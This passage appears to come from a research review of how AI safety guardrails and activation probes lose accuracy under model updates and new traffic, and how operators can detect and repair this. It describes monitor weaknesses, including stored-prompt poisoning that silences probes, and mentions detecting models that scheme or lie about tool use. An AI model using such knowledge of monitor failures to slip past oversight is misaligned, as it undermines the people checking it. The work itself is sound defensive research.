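A probe's inputs can also change when the protected model is updated, because the new version produces different activations for the same prompts. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, mostly left probes' performance intact, but fine-tuning often made probes unreliable. The study measured performance by AUROC, which can't show whether a probe's threshold still gives the intended FPR.

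Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the FPR directly. They trained linear probes on one version of a model, set the threshold to an FPR of 1%, and applied the unchanged probe and threshold to the next version. They used the same prompts before and after each of 16 public updates. Two of the updates appear with two datasets, which makes 18 comparisons. The table shows five of them:

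| Update | FPR, after ÷ before | Recall, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat version | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat version | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base versions | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat version | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

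In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) Recall nearly doubled too, so a company that tested the probe only on harmful prompts would think the update had improved it. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because recall fell by half while the probe flagged fewer benign prompts than before, which users wouldn't complain about.

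AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or drops below 0.70, and none of these probes was stale.

Most of the large changes occurred in the first phase of the experiment, when the FPR at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. All but one of the updates in that phase turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. In the second phase, which used chat models and later training steps, the FPR doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Later training steps may be less disruptive, but the two phases also used different prompt formats, so the experiment can't establish this.

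The content of the fine-tuning data also seems to matter, and training a model to be safer can disrupt the probe that protects it more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on three datasets and measured the probe's false positive rate at several layers. After 25 training steps, the rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with general instructions and 21 times the target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

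### Why the threshold fails while the ranking survives

An update mostly shifts and stretches the benign scores. Shire and Kim checked this by taking each benign prompt's old score $x$ and adjusting it only for the change in mean ($\mu$) and standard deviation ($\sigma$):

$$\tilde f(x) = \mu_1 + (x - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, which gives a false positive rate of 1%. If an update raises the average by one standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, the false positive rate rises to about 9%. If the update also increases the standard deviation by 20%, the rate rises to about 13%.

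In the second phase, this simple adjustment matched the change in false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons across layers. This makes the adjustment look more accurate than it is, because the rate barely changed in many of the comparisons, but it was also within that factor in 17 of the 22 where the rate did change. The adjustment uses scores measured after the update, so it can explain the change but not forecast it.

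Since the ranking survives, the simplest repair is to score the stored benign prompts with the updated model and set the threshold again. In the first phase, this returned the FPR to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons, without new labels, but it doesn't restore the original recall. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in FPR, recall was 35% at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

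Repairing the activations instead of the threshold is less reliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* recommends learning a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, which repaired every loss of AUROC that the study considered worth repairing. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this method with the old threshold. The AUROC stayed high with both, but the FPR was more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 tests with one version and in 13 with the other.

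Resetting the threshold is safe only if the stored prompts are benign. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was above the score of every benign prompt, and the probes flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A milder version of this problem could arise by accident if an operator collected "benign" prompts from recent traffic without removing the harmful ones. At an FPR of 1%, a few mislabelled prompts are enough to move the threshold.

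*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), an earlier study, added artificial changes to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier reads, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. According to Shire and Kim's summary, the classifier's AUROC fell to chance while its confidence stayed high. The study calls an error made with more than 80% confidence a silent failure, since a system that reviews only uncertain verdicts would never catch it. At the layer the probe used, none of the 16 real updates lowered the AUROC as far as these artificial changes did. The real updates are better evidence of what to expect from a new model release, although a larger change, such as a different architecture, could do more damage.

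A guard model takes only text as input, so updating the protected model doesn't change the guard's verdicts on prompts. But the guard's verdicts on responses can become less reliable, because the updated model's responses may differ from the old ones. Updating the guard can shift every score. Even a customer of a moderation API can then reset the threshold by rescoring a stored set of benign prompts, since this requires only the scores.

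## Can a loss of accuracy be noticed without labelled data?

Unlike the items in a published test, prompts sent to a deployed guard have no labels until someone reads them, which may happen weeks later or never. Reviewers mostly read flagged prompts, so they see false positives, but a harmful prompt that the guard passed looks like any other passed prompt. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until labels arrive. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, note that privacy rules sometimes make labelling impossible by forbidding staff to read users' prompts.

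### Why a steady flag rate proves nothing

The easiest figure to watch is the share of prompts that the guard flags. Suppose a guard screens a million prompts a month, 10,000 of them harmful, and users then start writing in an unfamiliar style:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 19,800 | 23,800 |
| Total flagged | 27,800 | 27,800 |
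| FNR | 20% | 60% |
| FPR | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The flag rate is the same in both months, although the guard misses three times as many harmful prompts in the second. Benign prompts are so much more common that a 0.4-point rise in the false positive rate offsets the loss of half the detections. The flag rate can also change while both error rates stay the same. If the number of harmful prompts doubled to 20,000, the guard in the first column would flag 35,600 prompts.

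*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, tracks block rates only to find examples worth investigating, and warns that they don't estimate either error rate. Reading the flagged prompts helps a little more, because it allows an estimate of precision, the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful. In the example, precision falls from 29% to 14%, but it would also fall if users sent fewer harmful prompts.

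### Watching for a change in the scores

Leong's monitor compares the guard's latest 100 or 200 scores with stored scores from ordinary traffic. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two distributions:

$$D = \max_s \,\bigl|F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s)\bigr|$$

Here $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, $D$ is at least 0.30. The monitor raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a limit, which Leong set by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts.

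Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind. Over 800 runs with four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor always raised an alarm eventually. In 106 runs, however, it did so before the change or on a matching stream with no change. Leong counts the other 694 (86.8%) as detections. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came 39.7 prompts after the change on average. The delay depended on both the classifier and the new prompts:

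| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Singlish prompts | Public jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 28 | 32 | 24 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 70 | 94 | 42 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 86 | 83 | 28 |

These delays apply when all the traffic changes at once. In a simulation where only part of it changed, that part had to make up 20% of the traffic for the monitor to detect the change at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when only 4% of the traffic had changed, but it took about 930 prompts.

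False alarms occurred on 2% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams, depending on the classifier. If the streams are independent, a service that screens 10,000 prompts a day, or 20 streams, would have a 33% to 86% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. The false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong combined ordinary questions with code, creative writing and longer conversations. Setting the limit again on the same mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

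A more basic problem is that the test measured whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a guard that correctly gives the new harmful prompts high scores will trigger the alarm, while a guard that fails by scoring them like ordinary messages won't.

### Adjusting the threshold after an alarm

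After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adjust the guard with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels $C(x)$ for a text $x$ instead of a single verdict. It aims for this guarantee:

$$P\bigl(\text{true label} \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the set should contain the true label at least 90% of the time. To achieve this, the operator takes each labelled example and calculates 1 minus the probability that the guard assigned to its true label. With 300 examples, the 271st smallest of these values becomes the threshold $q$. For a new text, the set includes every label with a probability of at least $1-q$. If $q$ is 0.3, a text with an unsafe probability of 0.82 gets the single label "unsafe". If the unsafe probability is 0.55, neither label reaches 0.7, so the guard abstains and can send the text to a reviewer.

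The guarantee requires the new text and the labelled examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as when they all come from one source. A change in traffic breaks this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all traffic. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the sets could omit the true label for every harmful prompt and still contain it for 90% of all prompts.

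Leong's system therefore recalculates $q$ after an alarm, giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. It estimates the weights by training a simple classifier to tell old texts from new ones. Because the weights are estimated and the calculation takes some shortcuts, this version has no strict guarantee, and it mostly failed. Without reweighting, the sets contained the true label for only 39.5% of paraphrased harmful prompts with DeBERTa and 17.5% with Llama Guard 3. Reweighting raised these figures to 78.5% and 19%, respectively.

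For three of the four classifiers, old and new texts were so easy to separate that every labelled example got the same minimum weight, which amounts to no reweighting. Compressing each text's representation to 32 numbers raised Llama Guard 3's coverage on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5%, though Leong did not measure this recovery for other kinds of change. The test was also unusually hard, because all the labelled examples were harmless and all the new texts counted as harmful. Better coverage may also come with more sets that contain both labels, which are always right but give no verdict. Leong did not measure how often this happened.

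### Comparing the guard with a second classifier

Another of Leong's monitors runs a second classifier on the same text and checks whether it disagrees with the guard. One version raises an alarm when the gap between the two scores is larger than it is on 95% of clean inputs. Another raises an alarm when the guard passes a prompt that a general language model scores at 0.5 or higher. In tests with prompts altered to fool the guard, second classifiers flagged most of the prompts that the guard let through.

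When two classifiers disagree, that alone doesn't show which is right, and they may share a weakness. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models Leong used as a second classifier, flagged 41 of 49 harmful prompts in English but only 31 in Spanish. If the guard also does worse in Spanish, the two will agree on many of its new misses.

A second model can also fail to return any score. With a limit of 16 output tokens, three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) returned nothing for any of the 100 test prompts because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. An operator can notice this failure without labels by counting missing scores.

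### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

*CorrectGuard* trains or prompts a separate model to predict whether a guard's verdict is right, given the text and the verdict. Faulkner and colleagues tested this on thirteen datasets, leaving each one out in turn. The best version overall gave GPT-5.4 instructions and ten examples chosen from the other datasets.

The comparison is with simply trusting every verdict, which is right as often as the guard is. The gain is how much more often GPT-5.4 was right:

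| Guard | Guard's accuracy | GPT-5.4's accuracy | Gain (points) | Wrong verdicts found | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 82.5% | 24.3 | 70% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 11.2 | 61% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 13.6 | 62% | 9 of 13 |

Faulkner and colleagues find that the gain shrinks as the guard improves. Three guards, two of them almost equally accurate, are thin evidence for a trend, but simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect one. Let $e$ be the share of verdicts that are wrong, $r$ the share of wrong verdicts that the predictor finds, and $d$ the share of correct verdicts that it wrongly doubts. Then:

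$$\text{gain} = e\,r - (1-e)\,d$$

Suppose $r$ is 60% and $d$ is 10%. A guard that is wrong 42% of the time then gains 19 points, and one that is wrong 32% of the time gains 12 points. A guard that is wrong only 5% of the time loses 6.5 points, because there are few errors to find and many correct verdicts to doubt. The break-even error rate is about 14%.

Guards usually make fewer errors than this on ordinary traffic because most of it is plainly benign. In the first month of the earlier example, only 2.2% of verdicts were wrong. With $r$ still at 60%, the predictor would have to flag fewer than about 1.3% of correct verdicts as wrong to be worth following. The test results seem to fit this, since two of the three GPT-5.4 versions brought no gain for Granite Guardian on OpenOrca, the only entirely benign dataset of the thirteen.

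Much of GPT-5.4's success may also come from judging the text better than these guards do. If so, this method is close to asking a second classifier. Comparing GPT-5.4's predictions with its own safe-or-unsafe verdicts would show how much the extra step adds.

An operator cannot reliably estimate the guard's current accuracy by averaging these predicted probabilities. The GPT-5.4 versions returned no probabilities, and the smaller models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of at least 20.6% on held-out datasets. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the predictions to rank verdicts. With the best predictor for each guard, an operator could keep the top-ranked 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%.

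Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use a similar idea to raise alarms. They train two probes on the guard's activations, one to estimate missed harm among "safe" verdicts and one to estimate false positives among "unsafe" verdicts. If the estimated errors among "safe" verdicts stay above their usual level, the monitor signals that the guard is probably missing more harm.

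Sandoval and Topcu tested their monitor by slowly adding a new category of harm to Llama Guard 3's traffic, raising its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor detected each of the ten categories tested, in every run. At the first alarm, the new category typically made up 11.5% of traffic, so about 420 items from it had already arrived. This is stronger evidence than Leong's because the monitor estimates errors instead of watching for any change. But Sandoval and Topcu note that some losses of accuracy won't change the monitor's signal, and they need newly labelled items to repair the probes after an alarm. Like other probes, theirs can't be used with a moderation API.

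### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A detector can measure how far each text is from the guard's training data instead of looking for errors. The training data of released guards is rarely public, so Feng, Srivastava and colleagues trained their own guard for *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), using about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests whether a monitor catches these failures.

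The most useful of their detectors calculates the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations $z$ and those of safe training conversations, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 10 has a distance of 3. A second detector uses perplexity, as the filter in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests did. Feng and colleagues add these scores to the guard's own score and set the threshold so that the combination flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall for a guard built on Gemma 2 9B:

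| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
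| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall, including on familiar conversations, rises from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* lists the distance detector at 17.4% on missing or failed tools instead of 2.7%, which puts that detector slightly ahead of the version with perplexity.

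The detectors help most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with insecure code or deception about tools. Perplexity helps little with the last two partly because it is an average over all tokens, which dilutes the effect of any unusual ones.

The 1% false positive rate also applies only to familiar text. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language unlike the training data. The guard alone flagged none of them, but with the distance detector it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the share flagged to 7.6%, while average recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%. None of the unsafe sets was in Swahili, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would still help with harmful Swahili text.

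### Why some labels are necessary

Adding the Swahili conversations worked because the researchers already knew they were safe. An operator who sees a sudden increase in unfamiliar text doesn't know whether it is safe. Suppose 3,000 prompts containing a new slang word arrive in a week and the guard gives them all a score of 0.1. If the word comes from a video game, the guard is right about all of them, but if it is a code word for illegal drugs, the guard could be wrong about all of them. The texts, scores and activations could be the same in both cases, so any monitor that uses only these would give the same result.

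Second classifiers and correctness predictors rely on their own training, which may be just as out of date as the guardrail's, so someone has to find out what at least some of the new prompts mean.

### A small audit of flagged and passed items

An audit supplies these labels by having people judge a random sample of the traffic without seeing the guard's verdicts. The sample needs both flagged and passed items. If $F$ is the number of flagged items, $P$ the number passed, $p$ the harmful share of the flagged sample and $m$ the harmful share of the passed sample, the estimated false negative rate is:

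$$\text{FNR} = \frac{P\,m}{P\,m + F\,p}$$

The flagged items are the easy part. In the example at the start of this section, 400 of them are enough to tell a precision of 29% from one of 14%. The passed items are much harder, because only 0.2% of them are harmful in the first month and 0.6% in the second. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two harmful items and then about six. With the typical number of harmful items in each sample, and treating precision as known, the 95% intervals for the FNR would be:

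| Passed items labelled | First month (true FNR 20%) | Second month (true FNR 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% to 47% | 35% to 76% |
| 5,000 | 10% to 31% | 51% to 68% |

With 1,000 labels the intervals overlap, so the audit might not reveal that the FNR has tripled. With 5,000 it almost certainly would.

The number of labels needed depends mainly on how rare the misses are:

| Goal | Passed items to label |
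|---|---|
| Show that under 1% are harmful, if the sample contains none | 299 |
| Show that under 0.1% are harmful, if the sample contains none | 2,995 |
| Estimate a share of 0.2% to within 0.1 points | about 7,700 |
| Estimate a share of 0.2% to within 0.04 points | about 48,000 |

The first two rows come from requiring the chance of finding no harmful items in $n$ draws, $(1-m)^n$, to be below 5%. If a sample of $n$ items contains no misses, the upper limit on $m$ is therefore about $3/n$.

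Label-free methods can reduce the number of labels an audit needs by showing where misses are likely. Suppose that 80% of the misses fall in the tenth of passed items that a second classifier or correctness predictor ranks as most likely to be misses. In the second month, labelling 500 items from that tenth and 500 from the rest would estimate the number of misses about as precisely as labelling 1,900 at random. The auditor has to weight the results, since each harmful item from that tenth stands for about 194 passed items and each one from the rest for about 1,750. Labelling only that tenth would take fewer labels, but the audit would then find none of the misses that the other model also overlooked.

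*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few labelled items with many unlabelled ones. It reports earlier and more accurate detection than methods that use only one kind, including in a test with a language model as the judge.

Separate results for each language or subject require many more labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed to certify that fewer than 10% of a classifier's accepted decisions are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, an 80% chance of certification takes 179 labelled decisions for a single group. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 22,500 in total. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. An operator with a small labelling budget would do better to audit a few groups where a change seems likely, along with a random sample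 of everything else.

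## Which changes to training and design reduce the loss?

When a guard misses too much new text, its operator can reset the threshold or split long inputs into chunks without changing the guard itself. Developers can also retrain it. Fomin tried seven fixes that only reworked existing training texts, and they barely narrowed the gap between familiar and held-out datasets. Bansal and Mishra had more success by training a classifier on languages from several clusters, which let it handle many other languages. Other developers have made larger changes, such as having the guard reason before it answers or training it on generated attacks.

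Evaluating a change requires both the guard's score on held-out text and the gap between that score and its score on familiar text. A change that raises both scores equally improves the guard without making it generalise better, because the gap stays the same.

### Reasoning before the verdict

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a guard based on Llama 3.1 8B. Before giving its verdict on a prompt, ARBITER writes a short argument for "safe", a short argument for "unsafe" and a comparison of the two, using at most 88 tokens. The base model generated the reasoning used for training, so the developers didn't need a larger model.

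The developers also changed how training weighs errors. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over all output tokens, so a one-word verdict counts for very little beside 88 tokens of reasoning. ARBITER's main training objective averages the error within each part of the output first:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lambda_c \cdot \frac{1}{|M_c|}\sum_{i \in M_c} -\log p(t_i)$$

Here $M_c$ is the set of tokens in part $c$, $p(t_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, and $\lambda_c$ is the weight of that part. The weight is 1 for the verdict and 0.1 for the reasoning.

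Islam and colleagues trained three versions, each on a different dataset, and tested each version on all three datasets. The table compares their F1 scores with those of other guards trained on the same data. LEG is an earlier, smaller guard by two of the same researchers. NVIDIA trained its guards to reason using examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

| Training data | Guard | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
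|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | LEG, large | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | NVIDIA, with reasoning | 85.7 | 83.4 | n/a |
| Aegis 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning | 83.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | ARBITER | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 81.9 | 88.9 | n/a |
| WildGuardMix | NVIDIA, with reasoning | 83.8 | 88.2 | n/a |
| WildGuardMix | Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning | 81.7 | 88.0 | 71.9 |
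| WildGuardMix | ARBITER | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | LEG, large | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |
| ToxicChat | Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning | 73.7 | 70.3 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | ARBITER | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

ARBITER, which is trained with reasoning, has the highest score in four of the six held-out combinations. But compared with the same base model trained without reasoning, it scores an average of only 1.0 point higher on held-out datasets and 1.8 points higher on familiar ones. Reasoning therefore didn't shrink the gap between familiar and held-out text, which was about 9 points without reasoning and 10 with it.

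The gain may not come from the reasoning. With two-sided reasoning but ordinary training, the average held-out score was 71.3, four points lower than with no reasoning. The experiment doesn't include a version with the new error weights and no reasoning, which could have separated the two effects. Two people read the reasoning for 200 prompts and found that ARBITER's verdict matched the comparison in its reasoning only about 85% of the time.

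ARBITER's errors changed considerably with its training data. On Aegis 2.0, it wrongly flagged 13% of benign prompts when trained on the same dataset and 38% when trained on WildGuardMix. On WildGuardMix, it missed 14% of harmful prompts when trained on the same dataset and 36% when trained on ToxicChat. Islam and colleagues compare ARBITER with the no-reasoning version only by F1, so it is unknown how reasoning affects the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged.

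The WildGuardMix version caught 96% of harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, with an FPR of 8%. Islam and colleagues count this as an out-of-domain result, but six of WildGuardMix's eight authors also worked on WildJailbreak, so the two datasets probably have much in common. XSTest is a better test because it comes from a different team. On XSTest, the same version caught 97% of harmful prompts, with an FPR of 5%.

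Reasoning increased the time per prompt from 0.07 to 0.66 seconds on the same hardware. According to Islam and colleagues, NVIDIA's researchers found that limiting reasoning to one sentence reduced the delay from 171% to 35%. The ARBITER team ran all of its own tests and planned to release the code and models once a venue accepted the paper.

### Specialised experts behind a router

A single model may have trouble learning very different rules, such as those for hate speech and for software that deletes files without permission. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, which divides the work among five small guards, called experts, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router, which is a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard model, sends each text to one or more experts, or to none if the text seems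 safe.

Mo and colleagues built the GuardZoo benchmark by relabelling 32,460 items from nine public datasets under one set of fifteen harm categories. Three language models agreed on the labels for 20,133 items, and people decided the other 12,327. The researchers then held out every item from ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. Because all items follow the same rules, differences in labelling policy, a common weakness of held-out tests, shouldn't explain errors on these two sources.

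The table compares RouteGuard with single guards fine-tuned on the same data. Category F1 measures how well each guard names the type of harm.

| Guard | Unsafe F1, familiar | Unsafe F1, held out | Category F1, familiar | Category F1, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard 8B | 91.5 | 66.3 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 90.5 | 66.1 | 70.4 | 46.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 44.3 |
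| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 71.8 | 23.1 |

RouteGuard is clearly better than a single fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 at naming the type of harm in held-out text, but the two perform almost the same at classifying text as safe or unsafe.

The two guards make different errors, though. With $N$ test items, the number of unsafe items a guard caught follows from its accuracy and F1:

$$\text{caught} = \frac{F_1\,(1-\text{accuracy})\,N}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

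On the 6,663 held-out items, RouteGuard's accuracy was 87.1% and Llama Guard 3's was 84.8%. RouteGuard caught about 850 unsafe items and Llama Guard 3 caught about 990, but Llama Guard 3 also wrongly flagged about 300 more safe items. Without a comparison at equal false-positive rates, it isn't clear which model separates safe from unsafe text better. RouteGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard, the model Mo and colleagues built it from, is much clearer. RouteGuard caught about 485 more unsafe items than Qwen3Guard and wrongly flagged only about 110 more safe ones.

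The 25-point fall in RouteGuard's F1 also overstates the loss, because F1 depends on the share of unsafe items in the test. The published scores imply that this share is at least 58% in the familiar test and at most 24% in the held-out one.

The held-out sources are only moderately new. Both have been public since 2023, so the base models may have trained on them. Mo and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test new languages or emerging types of threat. RouteGuard has a weakness that a single guard doesn't have. If the router sends a harmful text to no expert, the text passes without another check.

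The main practical advantage of combining a router with separate experts is that developers can add an expert for a new type of harm without retraining the others. In a simulation, researchers updated the router with 20% of the data from all subjects, and the system named categories better than single guards trained on one subject after another. The larger router still processes every text, so the 8-billion-parameter version needs at least as much computation as a single guard of that size.

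### Training on several input formats

A guard may recognise a request to leak private data when it appears in a prompt but miss the same request in a long conversation. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 1,000 examples from four public datasets in other formats, including conversations and logs of AI agents. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, to classify every version of an example the same way.

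This training made almost no difference on ordinary prompts and responses. Across eight tests, average F1 fell by 0.35 points, and no score changed by much more than one point. Most of these tests come from the same datasets as the 1,000 examples, so they aren't held out, but they show that the guard can still do its original task.

The gains appeared in unfamiliar formats. On DynaBench, which requires the guard to apply a policy supplied with the text, F1 rose from 56.7 to 74.9. On ATBench, a set of agent logs from another team, it rose from 9.8 to 66.4, and on PolicyGuardBench, which tests for policy violations, it rose from 4.3 to 64.8. Flagging every input can produce F1 scores close to 66.4 and 64.8, and the main results don't include UniGuard's false positive rate.

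Most of the improvement comes from ordinary training on the rewritten examples, which raised the guard's average F1 on the three tests from 23.6 to 55.7. The full method raised it to 68.7. Removing agent logs from the training data hurt the guard more than removing conversations, prompts or responses. The researchers don't claim that UniGuard handles new subjects as well as new formats.

UniGuard's confidence also became more reliable. During training, the method compares the guard's confidence on one version of an example with how well it classifies the other versions, and it penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Average expected calibration error on the three tests fell from 43.4% to 7.9%. Applying temperature scaling after training instead gave an error of 18.5%. More reliable confidence helps an operator who sends uncertain cases to reviewers. The guard still needs only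 one run per text.

### Policies supplied at run time

Some guards take a written policy as input along with each text, so an operator can add a rule without retraining. This addresses errors caused by gaps in a guard's built-in policy, but only if the guard can apply rules it never trained on.

Pham and colleagues tested two guards of this kind, DynaGuard and PolicyGuard, on each other's benchmarks. Neither guard is theirs, so this is an outside test. The table gives F1:

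| Guard | DynaBench | PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 4B | 75.5 | 59.3 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 70.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9 | 81.8 |

DynaGuard scored 28 points lower than PolicyGuard on PolicyGuardBench. That benchmark concerns the behaviour of AI agents, so an unfamiliar format may explain part of the difference. PolicyGuard scored 72 on DynaBench, nearly as high as DynaGuard. But Qwen3Guard, an ordinary content guard, also came close to DynaGuard, so PolicyGuard's score is weak evidence that it was applying the supplied rules.

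Abdullahi and colleagues' test with African policies is more encouraging, since DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard did well in English on rules created for that benchmark. But the conversations may have been easy to judge, because language models wrote each one to obey or break the rules. Reading a policy also doesn't prevent false positives. In Zhao and colleagues' multilingual test, gpt-oss-safeguard had a 27% false positive rate on simple requests.

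A stricter test would give the guard the same text twice, once with a policy that forbids it and once with a policy that permits it. A guard that ignores the policy would get one of the two wrong. Supplying a policy makes every input longer, which increases the compute needed.

### Synthetic attacks and matching harmless text

Developers can also generate attacks faster than they can collect them. ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN-Guard* describes a version of Qwen3Guard 8B trained against a program that keeps combining and altering known jailbreak strategies. The developers train the guard on attacks that fool its current version, along with harmless prompts disguised in the same ways.

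Across twelve benchmarks, average unsafe recall rose from 85.9% to 91.6%. The gain was 11 points on one jailbreak collection, JailbreakV, but only 3 on another, JailbreakHub. The attack program also draws on outside strategies, so it may already have covered some of these jailbreaks.

The reported FPR is weak evidence about whether this gain came with more false positives. The benign tests all use material such as school science questions, maths problems and news, and the original Qwen3Guard already flagged none of it. Recall on the harmful half of XSTest rose from 92% to 99.5%, but the developers give no result for the harmless half, where extra false positives would be more likely.

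Anthropic has tested synthetic data more extensively, though on a much narrower subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the developers first write lists of forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden and high-school chemistry is permitted. A language model writes prompts and responses for both lists, and the developers then vary them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques.

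The held-out test contained 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from this training process. The chatbot blocked 14% of them on its own and 95% with the classifiers. However, the attempts all concerned the same ten chemical-weapons questions, and the same company wrote the training data and the test. The developers also set the classifiers' thresholds to maximise detection on their jailbreak dataset, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high if that dataset included the held-out attempts.

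In these tests, detection at a fixed limit on false positives generally rose when developers used more training data, made it more varied by altering the texts in more ways, or used a larger classifier. Larger input classifiers also had a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attacks, which is direct evidence that they generalised better.

### What the classifiers cost on ordinary traffic

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. People attacked this version for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. An improved version for chemical weapons increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 real conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions. With a list that also covered biological,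 radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.7%.

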